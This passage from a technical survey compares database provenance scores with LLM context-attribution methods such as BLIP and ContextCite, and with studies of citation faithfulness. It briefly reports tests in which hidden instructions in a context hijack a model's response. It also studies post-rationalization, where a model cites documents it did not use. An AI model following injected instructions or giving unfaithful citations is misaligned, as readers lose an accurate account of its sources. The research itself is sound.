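This task is weakly monotonic. The chain from {1} goes through {1, 4} and {1, 2, 4} to the whole text, so it also covers those two selections. Adding one sentence to {1, 2, 3} gives the whole text. The selection {1, 2, 3} is minimal, because none of {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} is sufficient. But it contains {1}, which is sufficient, so it is not strictly minimal, and the theorem is false as stated.

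Assuming strong monotonicity fixes the proof. If P has a smaller sufficient part P′, we can delete any one sentence of P that is not in P′. The rest of P still contains P′, so it is sufficient, which means P was not minimal. A weaker assumption would also work, that whenever one sufficient selection contains another, a chain exists between them.

BLIP's two ways of deleting sentences give different results on the counterexample. Starting from the whole text, one-by-one deletion removes sentence 4 and then stops at {1, 2, 3}. The faster variant removes sentence 4, then sentences 2 and 3 together, and reaches {1}. For a similar task, in which only {1}, {1, 2, 3} and the whole text are sufficient, the paper states that BLIP cannot return {1}. This is true of one-by-one deletion, but the faster variant reaches {1} in that task too.

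BLIP's results are minimal in any case, because that guarantee does not depend on the theorem. It is unknown how many are strictly minimal, because a high rate of weak monotonicity does not imply strict minimality and the experiment on strong monotonicity did not count tasks. Short results could be checked directly. A minimal selection of five sentences has 31 proper subsets, including the empty one, and BLIP has already tested the five largest.

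Even a strictly minimal selection may not be the smallest one in the text that reproduces the answer. A long passage and a short sentence may each produce the answer on their own, and the search may return either.

### Whether the same text gives the same answer

Every step of the search relies on the model giving the same result when it is run again on the same text. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same text always gives the same output.

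Lin and colleagues ran questions from three datasets 50 times each at temperature 0 and measured how many of the 50 answers matched the most common one. Depending on the model and dataset, 93 to 99% matched it word for word, and 97 to 99.8% matched it in meaning, as judged by a language model. The paper's summary of "more than 99%" is therefore slightly too high for some combinations.

These were mostly questions with short, definite answers. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini open-ended prompts, such as a request for gardening advice, 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0. The number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs, or roughly five to seven per prompt. Nicholson compared only the wording, so many of these outputs may have meant the same thing. Still, a judge has much more to decide when the answer is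 a paragraph rather than a name.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this order changes between runs. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch influences how it splits up the arithmetic, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. Software can avoid this, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

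If two answers have probabilities within 0.01 of each other, such as 0.43 and 0.425, BLIP treats both as the model's answer. Variation in the probabilities matters most in these close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation for single tokens and found it significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

Temperature 0 is no longer available for some newer models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, neither does Claude 5 Sonnet. With such models, a selection reproduces the answer only with some probability, so a search that runs each test only once can make mistakes. If 20 of its tests should fail and each has a 2% chance of passing by luck, about one search in three would delete a sentence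 that the answer needs. Running the final selection several more times would expose most of these errors.

### Enough for the model and enough for a reader

A context that is sufficient for a particular model may not be sufficient for a person. If the prompt contains only the sentence "The Red team's office is in Oslo", a model asked which cities have staff may well answer "Oslo", although the prompt doesn't say that the team has any members. BLIP would then delete Ana's sentence, and the reader would see only half of the argument. If the model gives the same answer without any text, BLIP can delete everything.

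Lin and colleagues call a selection a true provenance if it enables a human to arrive at the model's answer. They note that no true provenance exists if the question is ambiguous, for example if it asks for Amazon's revenue without specifying the period. None exists for a wrong answer either, since no evidence should lead a person to it. BLIP still returns a selection in these cases, and for a wrong answer it can help the reader see which sentences the model can misread.

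A correct answer can also be traced to the wrong evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a scientific article was published. Two passages give the year, but so does a reference list entry for a different article from the same year. The entry reproduces the answer without supporting it, and the paper leaves it to a human to notice this.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, 2026) found a related problem with methods that shorten a text before a model reads it. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a tool that deletes words raised the share of correct verdicts by 21 points, but Yao could not show that this gain depended on the remaining words. A model can reach the right verdict from a text that no longer contains the evidence.

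Lin and colleagues asked eight people to judge the evidence for answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. The participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's selections at 4.75 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.1 for retrieved passages, and judged that the selections contained the right amount of information in 82% of cases. Eight people and twelve questions are too few for these figures to be precise. In the remaining cases, the model needed either less or more information than the participants did. One selection named an officer as "involved" without making clear whether he had used force, which was enough for the model but not for the participants. Another included an earlier mention of Amazon that the model needed and the participants did not.

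For some questions, a minimal selection reproduces the answer but does little to explain it, even if the model makes no mistakes. Lin and colleagues consider their method useful for positive queries and for totals that can only grow, such as counts. Averages are a problem, as they are in databases. Lin and colleagues point out that {3} is a minimal selection for the average of the numbers 1 to 5. BLIP's deletion phase would not find this selection if it started from all five numbers. Assuming exact arithmetic, it could delete only the 3, leaving 1, 2, 4 and 5, which also average 3.

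### Testing afterwards and tracking during evaluation

A database system can track origins while it evaluates a query, whereas BLIP treats the model as a black box and tests it after it has answered. BLIP therefore works with any model that accepts a prompt, including those whose developers keep the parameters secret. Like minimal witnesses, sufficient contexts do not depend on how the computation is written. Two models that gave the same answers on every part of a text would have the same sufficient contexts, even if their internals differed.

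However, each test is a new run on a different text. It can show that the selected sentences are sufficient to produce the answer without the others, but not that the model used them in the original run. For the Oslo question, BLIP returned the sentences giving Ana's team and the Red team's office. In the original run, with all five sentences in the prompt, the model may have relied on the sentences about Cai and the Blue team instead, and no test on a shorter text can settle that.

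Tracking is also still better where it is possible. Embeddings are poor at ranking text by whether it meets a logical condition. If a user asks for the records in which a value equals 4, and all values lie between 3 and 5, embeddings rate every record as about equally relevant. For these questions, Lin and colleagues recommend having the language model translate the question into SQL and a database compute the answer and its provenance.

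## Measuring how much each input contributed

Someone who has to check thousands of rows needs to know where to start, but witnesses do not rank the inputs by importance. The simplest score is the deletion effect, which is how much the result changes in the removal test. It is zero for all five tuples behind Oslo. To handle such cases, database researchers have defined scores that also measure a tuple's effect after other tuples have been removed.

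### Causes and responsibility

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapted a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to database queries. They divide the tuples into endogenous ones, which are possible causes, and exogenous ones, which always stay in place. For an endogenous tuple t, the definitions are:

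- t is a counterfactual cause of an answer if removing t alone makes the answer disappear.
- t is an actual cause if it has a contingency set. This is a set of other endogenous tuples, possibly empty, such that the answer survives the removal of the set but disappears if t goes as well.
- The responsibility of t is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. A tuple that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0.

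Oslo is an answer if the database contains s1 together with r1 or r2, or r3 together with s2. With all five tuples endogenous, the responsibilities are:

| Tuple | Smallest contingency sets | k | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (Red team's office) | {s2}, {r3} | 1 | 1/2 |
| s2 (Blue team's office) | {s1} | 1 | 1/2 |
| r3 (Cai) | {s1} | 1 | 1/2 |
| r1 (Ana) | {r2, r3}, {r2, s2} | 2 | 1/3 |
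| r2 (Ben) | {r1, r3}, {r1, s2} | 2 | 1/3 |

Ana's tuple becomes decisive only after two removals, Ben's tuple and one that breaks the Blue team's link to Oslo. The result also depends on which tuples are treated as endogenous. If the offices are exogenous, each employee alone is enough to produce Oslo, so all three have responsibility 1/3, down from 1/2 in Cai's case.

Meliou and colleagues demonstrate such a ranking on a film database. A user asks for the genres of films directed by someone named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's fantasy and horror films, and is surprised to find "Musical" among the answers. Ten director and film tuples contributed to that answer. The film *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical, shares the highest responsibility, 1/3, with three directors named Burton, whose presence reveals that the query was ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, one of several musicals by Humphrey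 Burton, has a responsibility of only 1/5.

### Shapley values

Responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency set, so it does not reflect how many other situations make a tuple decisive. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members, takes all of them into account. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) applies it to databases. The endogenous tuples are added to the exogenous ones one at a time in random order, and the Shapley value of t is the average change in the query's result when t is added.

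Let v(B) be 1 if the tuples in B give the answer Oslo and 0 otherwise. With n tuples, all endogenous, the Shapley value of t is the sum, over all sets B of other tuples, of

|B|! · (n − |B| − 1)! / n! · (v(B ∪ {t}) − v(B))

The fraction is the probability that exactly the tuples in B come before t. For n = 5 it is 1/5, 1/20, 1/30, 1/20 and 1/5 for sets of size 0 to 4. Adding s1 produces Oslo if B contains r1 or r2 but does not already contain both r3 and s2. Two such sets have one tuple ({r1} and {r2}), five have two, and two have three. The same count for the other tuples gives:

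| Tuple | Sets of size 1, 2 and 3 in which it is decisive | Calculation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2, 5, 2 | 2/20 + 5/30 + 2/20 | 11/30 |
| s2, r3 | 1, 3, 1 | 1/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 | 1/5 |
| r1, r2 | 1, 2, 0 | 1/20 + 2/30 | 7/60 |

The five values add up to 1, the value of the whole answer. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide a total that satisfies a few natural conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that an input's share in the sum of two results is the sum of its shares in each.

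Shapley values also work for numerical results, where responsibility is less suitable because it depends only on whether the result changes. For example, if Ana has 2 years of service, Ben has 4 and Cai has 6, the average is 4. With the average of an empty table counted as 0, Ben's Shapley value is 4/3, although deleting his row leaves the average unchanged. Cai's is 17/6 and Ana's is −1/6, and the three sum to 4. Ana's value is negative because adding her 2 years usually lowers the average of those already present.

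The Banzhaf value is closely related to the Shapley value but gives every set B the same weight. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) describes it in terms of probability. If every other tuple is kept or dropped by a coin toss, the Banzhaf value of t is the chance of getting the answer when t is present minus the chance when t is absent. It is 9/16 for s1, 5/16 for s2 and r3, and 3/16 for r1 and r2. These scores do not add up to 1, but they rank the tuples in the same order as the Shapley values.

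One example has three separate routes between two points, made up of one, two and three links. Every link has responsibility 1/3, since it becomes decisive once the other two routes are cut. Banzhaf values are higher for links on shorter routes, because those links need fewer other links to connect the points and so make a difference in more situations. The values are about 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link of the middle route and 0.09 for each link of the longest.

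### The cost of exact scores

Actual causes are easy to find for queries built from selection, projection and join. Meliou and colleagues prove that if one drops the exogenous tuples from every witness and keeps only the sets that are then minimal, the tuples in those sets are exactly the actual causes. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) reports that finding them remains tractable when a query also uses union.

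Computing a tuple's responsibility requires finding its smallest contingency set. This is fast for linear queries, whose tables can be ordered so that each shared column occurs only in neighboring tables. The Oslo query has two tables, so it is linear. Its tuples form a network in which r1 links Ana to Red and s1 links Red to Oslo. A contingency set for r1 must cut every route to Oslo except the one through r1 and s1, and standard network flow algorithms find the smallest such cut. For other queries, such as one that looks for triangles across three tables, computing responsibility is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every database.

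Livshits and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no queries that use no table twice, exact Shapley values are tractable if the query is hierarchical and intractable otherwise. In a hierarchical query, the sets of tables that contain any two joined columns are either disjoint or nested. Every query on two tables is hierarchical, including the Oslo query. A non-hierarchical query needs at least three tables. An example is checking whether any permanent employee is on an active team, using tables of permanent employees, team memberships and active teams. Employees occur in the first two tables and teams in the last two, so the sets overlap without being nested. This query is linear, so responsibility is easy to compute for it even though the Shapley value is not.

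Sampling random orders gives good approximations of Shapley values for all positive queries. Exact computation has also become faster in practice. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) treats interchangeable tuples such as r1 and r2 together and computes the scores of all tuples at once. On more than a million test cases, this was up to 1,000 times faster than earlier exact algorithms.

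Responsibility and the Shapley value give s1 different scores, 1/2 and 11/30, but both are exact. Anyone who has the tables, the query and the list of endogenous tuples will get the same results, and rewriting the query in an equivalent form does not change them. A score is therefore as well defined as a set of tuples, provided that the function and the intervention are fixed. The function must give a result for every subset of the inputs, and the intervention is a rule for what it means to remove an input. Defining these scores, like defining witnesses, does not require knowing the operators, so the same scores can be defined for a language model.

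### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced context attribution as the task of scoring each part of a context by its importance to a given response. The function in their method is the probability of the original response, and the intervention is deleting text. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets of the parts, keeping each part with probability 1/2.
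3. For each subset, run the model to find the probability p that it would produce the original response, word for word.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), known as the logit. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear fit.
5. Fit a linear function b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the logits, where vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the score of part i.

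The response stays fixed, so the model generates it only once. For a long response, the probability p is so small that its logit nearly equals the log-probability. To score a single statement within a response, the method uses the probability of that statement given the text before it.

The linear fit has more unknowns than measurements when the context is long. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and ContextCite uses only 32 subsets. The method therefore relies on the assumption that few sentences matter. It fits the weights with LASSO, which penalizes their total size and so sets most of them to exactly zero.

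With every subset included and no penalty, each part's least-squares weight is the average logit with the part minus the average logit without it, because each part is present or absent independently with equal probability. This is the Banzhaf value, a score that database researchers also use, computed for the logit instead of a yes-or-no answer. ContextCite is therefore a sampled and penalized version of that score. For example, if a model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.99 when the sentences in its prompt imply it and 0.01 when they do not, the logit is about 4.6 or −4.6. The weights are then 5.2 for the Red team's office, 2.9 for Cai and for the Blue team's office, and 1.7 for Ana and for Ben.

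Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell after they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on similarity in meaning, on gradients and on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When they hid instructions in the context that hijacked the model's response, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is a favorable case for a deletion method, because nothing else in the context would produce the hijacked response.

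The score depends on the exact wording of the response. If deleting a sentence makes the model write "The city is Oslo" instead of "Oslo", the probability of the original response falls even though the answer is the same. BLIP compares answers by meaning, so it would treat the two answers as the same.

### Leaving out one part at a time

A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting one part of the context, usually as the fall in the log-probability of the response. It is simpler than ContextCite's score and stays closer to the user's prompt, because it removes only one part at a time, whereas ContextCite averages over prompts with about half of the text missing. It requires one run of the model per part, which takes a lot of computation if the parts are single tokens and the prompt has 100,000 of them.

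Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, present a method that estimates all leave-one-out results with a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the length of the prompt. It relies on partial deletion. Each token i has a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the attention that other tokens pay to it by 1 − wᵢ. At 0 the token is fully present, and at 1 it is masked. The log-probability of the response becomes a smooth function φ(w), which one can expand around the full prompt as a Taylor series:

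φ(w) = φ(0) + (terms of degree 1) + (terms of degree 2) + …

The terms of degree 1 are the gradient, which a single backward pass computes for all tokens. The terms of higher degree describe curvature and interactions between tokens. For n tokens, degree r has nʳ coefficients, which is far too many to compute one by one, so the method estimates the ones it needs from how the gradient changes along random directions. It then computes the exact effect of removing the tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

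The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which comes from a similar method for training data. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of degree r. The function φ is stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

where α(B) does not depend on r or on the length of the prompt. High-degree interactions must therefore fade quickly. Under this assumption, all n estimates are within ε · α(4) of the true values with a probability of 99%. The number of evaluations is at most proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, or to n if that is smaller. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies √(log(1/ε))/ε by about 14. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that gets the same kind of information from each evaluation can manage with substantially fewer.

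Each evaluation also computes derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's parameters. Masking also differs from deleting text because the remaining tokens keep their positions. Liaw and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to partially delete a token and that some methods will be unstable.

In a small experiment, they gave Llama-3.2-1B a prompt with 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer. They evaluated the removal of that item exactly and applied the method to the other 11. The estimated size of the coefficients fell as the degree rose from 1 to 4. This is consistent with stability but cannot establish it for higher degrees, longer prompts or larger models. They call the experiment a proof of concept. For 12 items, removing each one in turn may be faster than using the method.

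Even a perfect estimate keeps the weakness of the removal test, which gives all five sentences about the company a score of zero.

### What single scores lose

The weakness is easiest to see with two passages, a and b, and a model whose output is 1 if it gives the original answer and 0 if it does not. Either each passage is enough by itself, or the model needs both:

| Measure | Each passage suffices | Both are needed |
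|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Linear fit | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Minimal witnesses | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |

Leave-one-out scores cannot distinguish two passages that each suffice from two irrelevant ones. The linear fit shows that the passages matter, but it gives them the same weights whether either one suffices or both are needed. Using the logit scale does not solve this, even when the fit is perfect. If the logit is −5 + 10a + 10b, either passage alone raises the probability of the answer from 0.7% to 99.3%. If it is −15 + 10a + 10b, one passage alone leaves the probability at 0.7%, and both together raise it to 99.3%. Both weights are 10 in each case. Only the constant differs, and ContextCite does not include it in its scores.

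For the five sentences about the company, no linear function can identify the sufficient sets, even with the constant. The sets {r1, s1} and {r3, s2} each imply Oslo, while {r1, s2} and {r3, s1} do not. The two sufficient sets together contain the same four sentences as the two insufficient ones, so a linear function gives both pairs the same total score. The two sufficient sets therefore cannot both score above a threshold that the two insufficient sets score below. The Banzhaf values rank the sentences about Cai and the Red team's office, which together don't show where anyone works, above those about Ana and the Red team's office, which together imply Oslo. The linear fit's predictions still have a correlation of 0.76 with the true outputs over all 32 subsets, so a fit can be good on average and seriously wrong about particular sets.

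Measurements on real models suggest that additive scores often work well but do worse when facts have to be combined. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured how well the order of ContextCite's predictions matched the order of the actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. On questions about a single Wikipedia article, ContextCite scored 0.90 to 0.97 across three models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it scored 0.77 to 0.87, the lowest of the three main datasets for every model.

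Redundancy also appears in their data. They gave models cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each. With Qwen3 32B, the passage ContextCite ranked highest, given alone, produced 57% of the accuracy gain from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain, because the other passages largely made up for it.

### Answers the model already knew

A model's parameters can make up for a missing passage in the same way. Most models would say that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* even without his biography in the prompt. The empty set is then the only minimal witness. Unless part of the context misleads the model, every subset of the context produces the same answer, so all deletion effects, responsibilities and Shapley values are zero. Measuring the answer's probability, rather than only whether the model gives that answer, may still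 show a small effect if the biography makes the model more certain.

The exact counterpart in a database is an answer that the exogenous tuples produce alone. No endogenous tuple is then a cause of the answer, and Livshits and colleagues subtract whatever the exogenous tuples yield by themselves before dividing the rest. A model's parameters act like exogenous tuples here, so if they alone produce a statement, zero is the correct measure of how much the context added. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to attribute a statement to no part of the context if the model relies on what it learned in training. But the scores would be equally low if the model read the name in the biography and would otherwise have remembered it.

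To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and kept a second collection out of training. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with three passages from each collection, in random order. They applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite and a fast approximation of leave-one-out, to each model before and after the additional training.

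The passage rankings changed considerably. Agreement between the two versions of a model was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer does so regardless of what the model has learned. However, a score that measures the effect of deleting a passage should change somewhat, since the trained model no longer needs the same passages. Additional training can also alter a model in ways unrelated to the knowledge it gains, which may account for part of the change.

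They also checked whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from new ones. Their rules classed a passage as already known if removing it had little effect. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only questions that the trained model, but not the original model, could answer without context. On such questions, removing a new passage should matter as little as removing a familiar one, so deletion effects can hardly distinguish the two.

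Signals inside the network may help where deletion fails. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell whether an answer comes from the context or from memory. To get examples with a known source, they took names from Wikipedia passages and asked the model for each name without the passage. If the model could supply the name, they deleted it from the passage so that the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise they left it in, so the answer had to come from the passage. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

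The probes reached a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed part of the answer but not most of it. The probes were also 92 to 99% accurate on two other question sets, but these results are weaker evidence. Every question in one set came with a passage that contained the answer, and no question in the other came with a passage, so the probes could have reached this accuracy just by detecting whether there was a passage.

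Brink and colleagues therefore ran harder tests. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the unrelated passage contained the answer's words, a linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. Both probes must rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt.

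This matters for the Darwin case, in which either the context or the model's memory is enough to produce the answer. The probe attributed 87.1% of such answers to the context, and Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly rely on the context when both sources are available. But each of the probe's training examples had only one available source, and no independent record shows which source the model used when it had two. The figure could reflect the model's reliance on the context, the probe's sensitivity to matching words, or both. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, must be retrained for each model, and identifies only the kind of source, not the specific passage.

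## Whether a citation names the source the model used

A citation points to a particular document, and readers can follow it without access to the model's activations. But when a model writes its citations along with its answer, they are part of its output, so they may not name the source the model used.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. Let A be the set of retrieved documents in the context, s a statement in the answer, and a the document that the model cites for s. The citation is faithful if:

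1. a is in A,
2. a supports s, and
3. a causally affected s.

A citation that meets the second condition is correct. Faithfulness therefore requires both support and use.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains this fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model instead generated the answer from its parameters and then searched for a document that supported it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Post-rationalization can also lead to incorrect citations, for example if the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". The output alone does not show whether a correct citation is faithful or post-rationalized.

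Systems such as RARR look for sources only after the model has answered, so they post-rationalize by design. It is harder to tell whether a citation names the source the model used when a system retrieves documents first and then writes the answer and its citations together.

### A citation as a claim about a witness

In database terms, a model that cites documents for a statement claims that they are a witness for it. Let C be the set of cited documents. Two tests suggest themselves:

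- **Sufficiency:** does the model make the same statement when its context contains only C?
- **Necessity:** does the statement disappear when the context contains everything except C?

Lin and colleagues asked models to name their own evidence and found that the models did not always pass the first test. Even passing it proves little if the model would give the same answer without any documents.

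The second test fails when sources overlap. Suppose the context contains a company's handbook and its newsletter, and both state that the Red team's office is in Oslo. The model answers "Oslo" and cites the handbook. Removing either document alone leaves the answer unchanged, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

Contingency sets solve this problem. The newsletter is a contingency set for the handbook, and the handbook is one for the newsletter, so both are actual causes with responsibility 1/2. The tests give different results in three situations:

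| Situation | Handbook alone gives "Oslo" | Removing the handbook changes the answer | Removing it changes the answer once the newsletter is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the handbook states the fact | yes | yes | yes |
| Both documents state it | yes | no | yes |
| The model already knows it | yes | no | no |

Five retrieved documents have only 32 subsets, so running the model once on each subset would find every contingency set, if the answers do not vary between runs.

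This shows that the handbook could have been the source of the answer, but not that it was. The handbook and the newsletter get the same score whichever one the model used. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in tests that hide parts of a document. Hiding one passage tests whether the answer needs that passage, and hiding every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but neither test shows which copy the model used.

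They tested four models on questions about long documents in which the required fact appears more than once, often in a chart and again in a sentence. The table shows how many of each model's correct answers stayed correct:

| Model | Annotated source hidden | All known copies hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

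For 41 to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, hiding the annotated source made no difference but hiding every copy made the answer wrong. A test that deleted only the annotated source would have missed that these answers depended on the document. The figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because they had copies. In a broader sample from one of the benchmarks, about a fifth of the questions had a copy outside the annotated source.

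### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization with a different intervention. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered real user queries from the Natural Questions dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then appended a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to another document and asked again.

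The statement reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers. Among these, the model cited the altered document in

- 57% of cases if it had judged the document relevant but had not cited it,
- 55% if it had cited the document for something else, and
- 12% if the document was a random one.

Planted words attracted a citation 57% of the time in the condition where they worked best. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

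The experiment also lacked a control to show how often the model would have cited the document without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They planted the four consecutive words of a sentence that had the most characters in total, and subtracted the control rate from the planted rate:

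attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks the most probable token. For a passage from an unrelated question, the control required new runs. Across all datasets, the models cited the unrelated passage without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

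The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. After planting, the base model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90% of cases. That rate alone is not evidence of post-rationalization, because the experimenters had chosen passages that the model already cited, so the control rate was 100%. If we count only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the control rate is almost zero and the attributable rate is 11 to 20%.

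The main results are for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. They include three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs, in this case mainly for correct final answers:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
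| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did measurably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase of 3 percentage points on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. This is unsurprising, since the agents' rewards did not depend on whether they cited the right passage. The agents had learned to search for their own passages, but in this experiment all the models worked from the same five, so the results do not show how faithfully the agents cite in normal use.

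### What a moved citation proves

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the question is who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The base model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. The experimenters then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in its context.

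The control shows that the planted words moved the citation, but not why. The model may be matching words superficially, or it may be responding to the change in the passage's content. In the Joker example, superficial matching is more likely, because the four planted words are an unfinished sentence that does not mention the film. But if the planted words are "office is in Oslo" and the passage is a note about the Red team, the note now supports the answer as well as the handbook does. A model that cites the note may be citing correctly, and may even have taken the answer from it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, but they did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

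Even a clearly wrong citation in the second run does not prove that the original one was unfaithful, because the model may well have used the article it cited in the first run, which supports the answer. The third condition for faithfulness concerns the document's effect on the statement, not how the model chose the citation, so a model that takes an answer from a document and then finds that document again by matching words has cited it faithfully. A model that always answers from memory and then carefully picks the best supporting passage would pass the planting test, although none of its citations would be faithful. The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation. A poor result is a reason to distrust a model's citations, but the test does not measure how many of them are unfaithful.

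Experiments on a model's internal activations also suggest superficial matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", changing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model apparently detects that the question and the document mention the same thing. The activation at the answer itself was not among the most influential, and van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can choose a citation in parallel with producing the answer. They studied only one model and located the mechanism using questions with a single sentence structure.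 Matching names will also often find the right document, so the mechanism explains how unfaithful citations can arise but not how common they are.

### Changing the fact in every passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests more directly whether an answer depends on the context. The researchers take a number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a year, replace it with a false one in every passage, and ask again. A model that gives the false number relied on the passages, while one that repeats the original relied on memory. Because every copy is changed, the test can detect reliance on the passages even when several of them contain the same number.

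Missing even one copy of the original number can make the test unreliable. An early version left passage titles unedited, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading. For Qwen2.5-7B, editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the number lowered the measured rate of answers from memory to 8.2%, from 18.7%.

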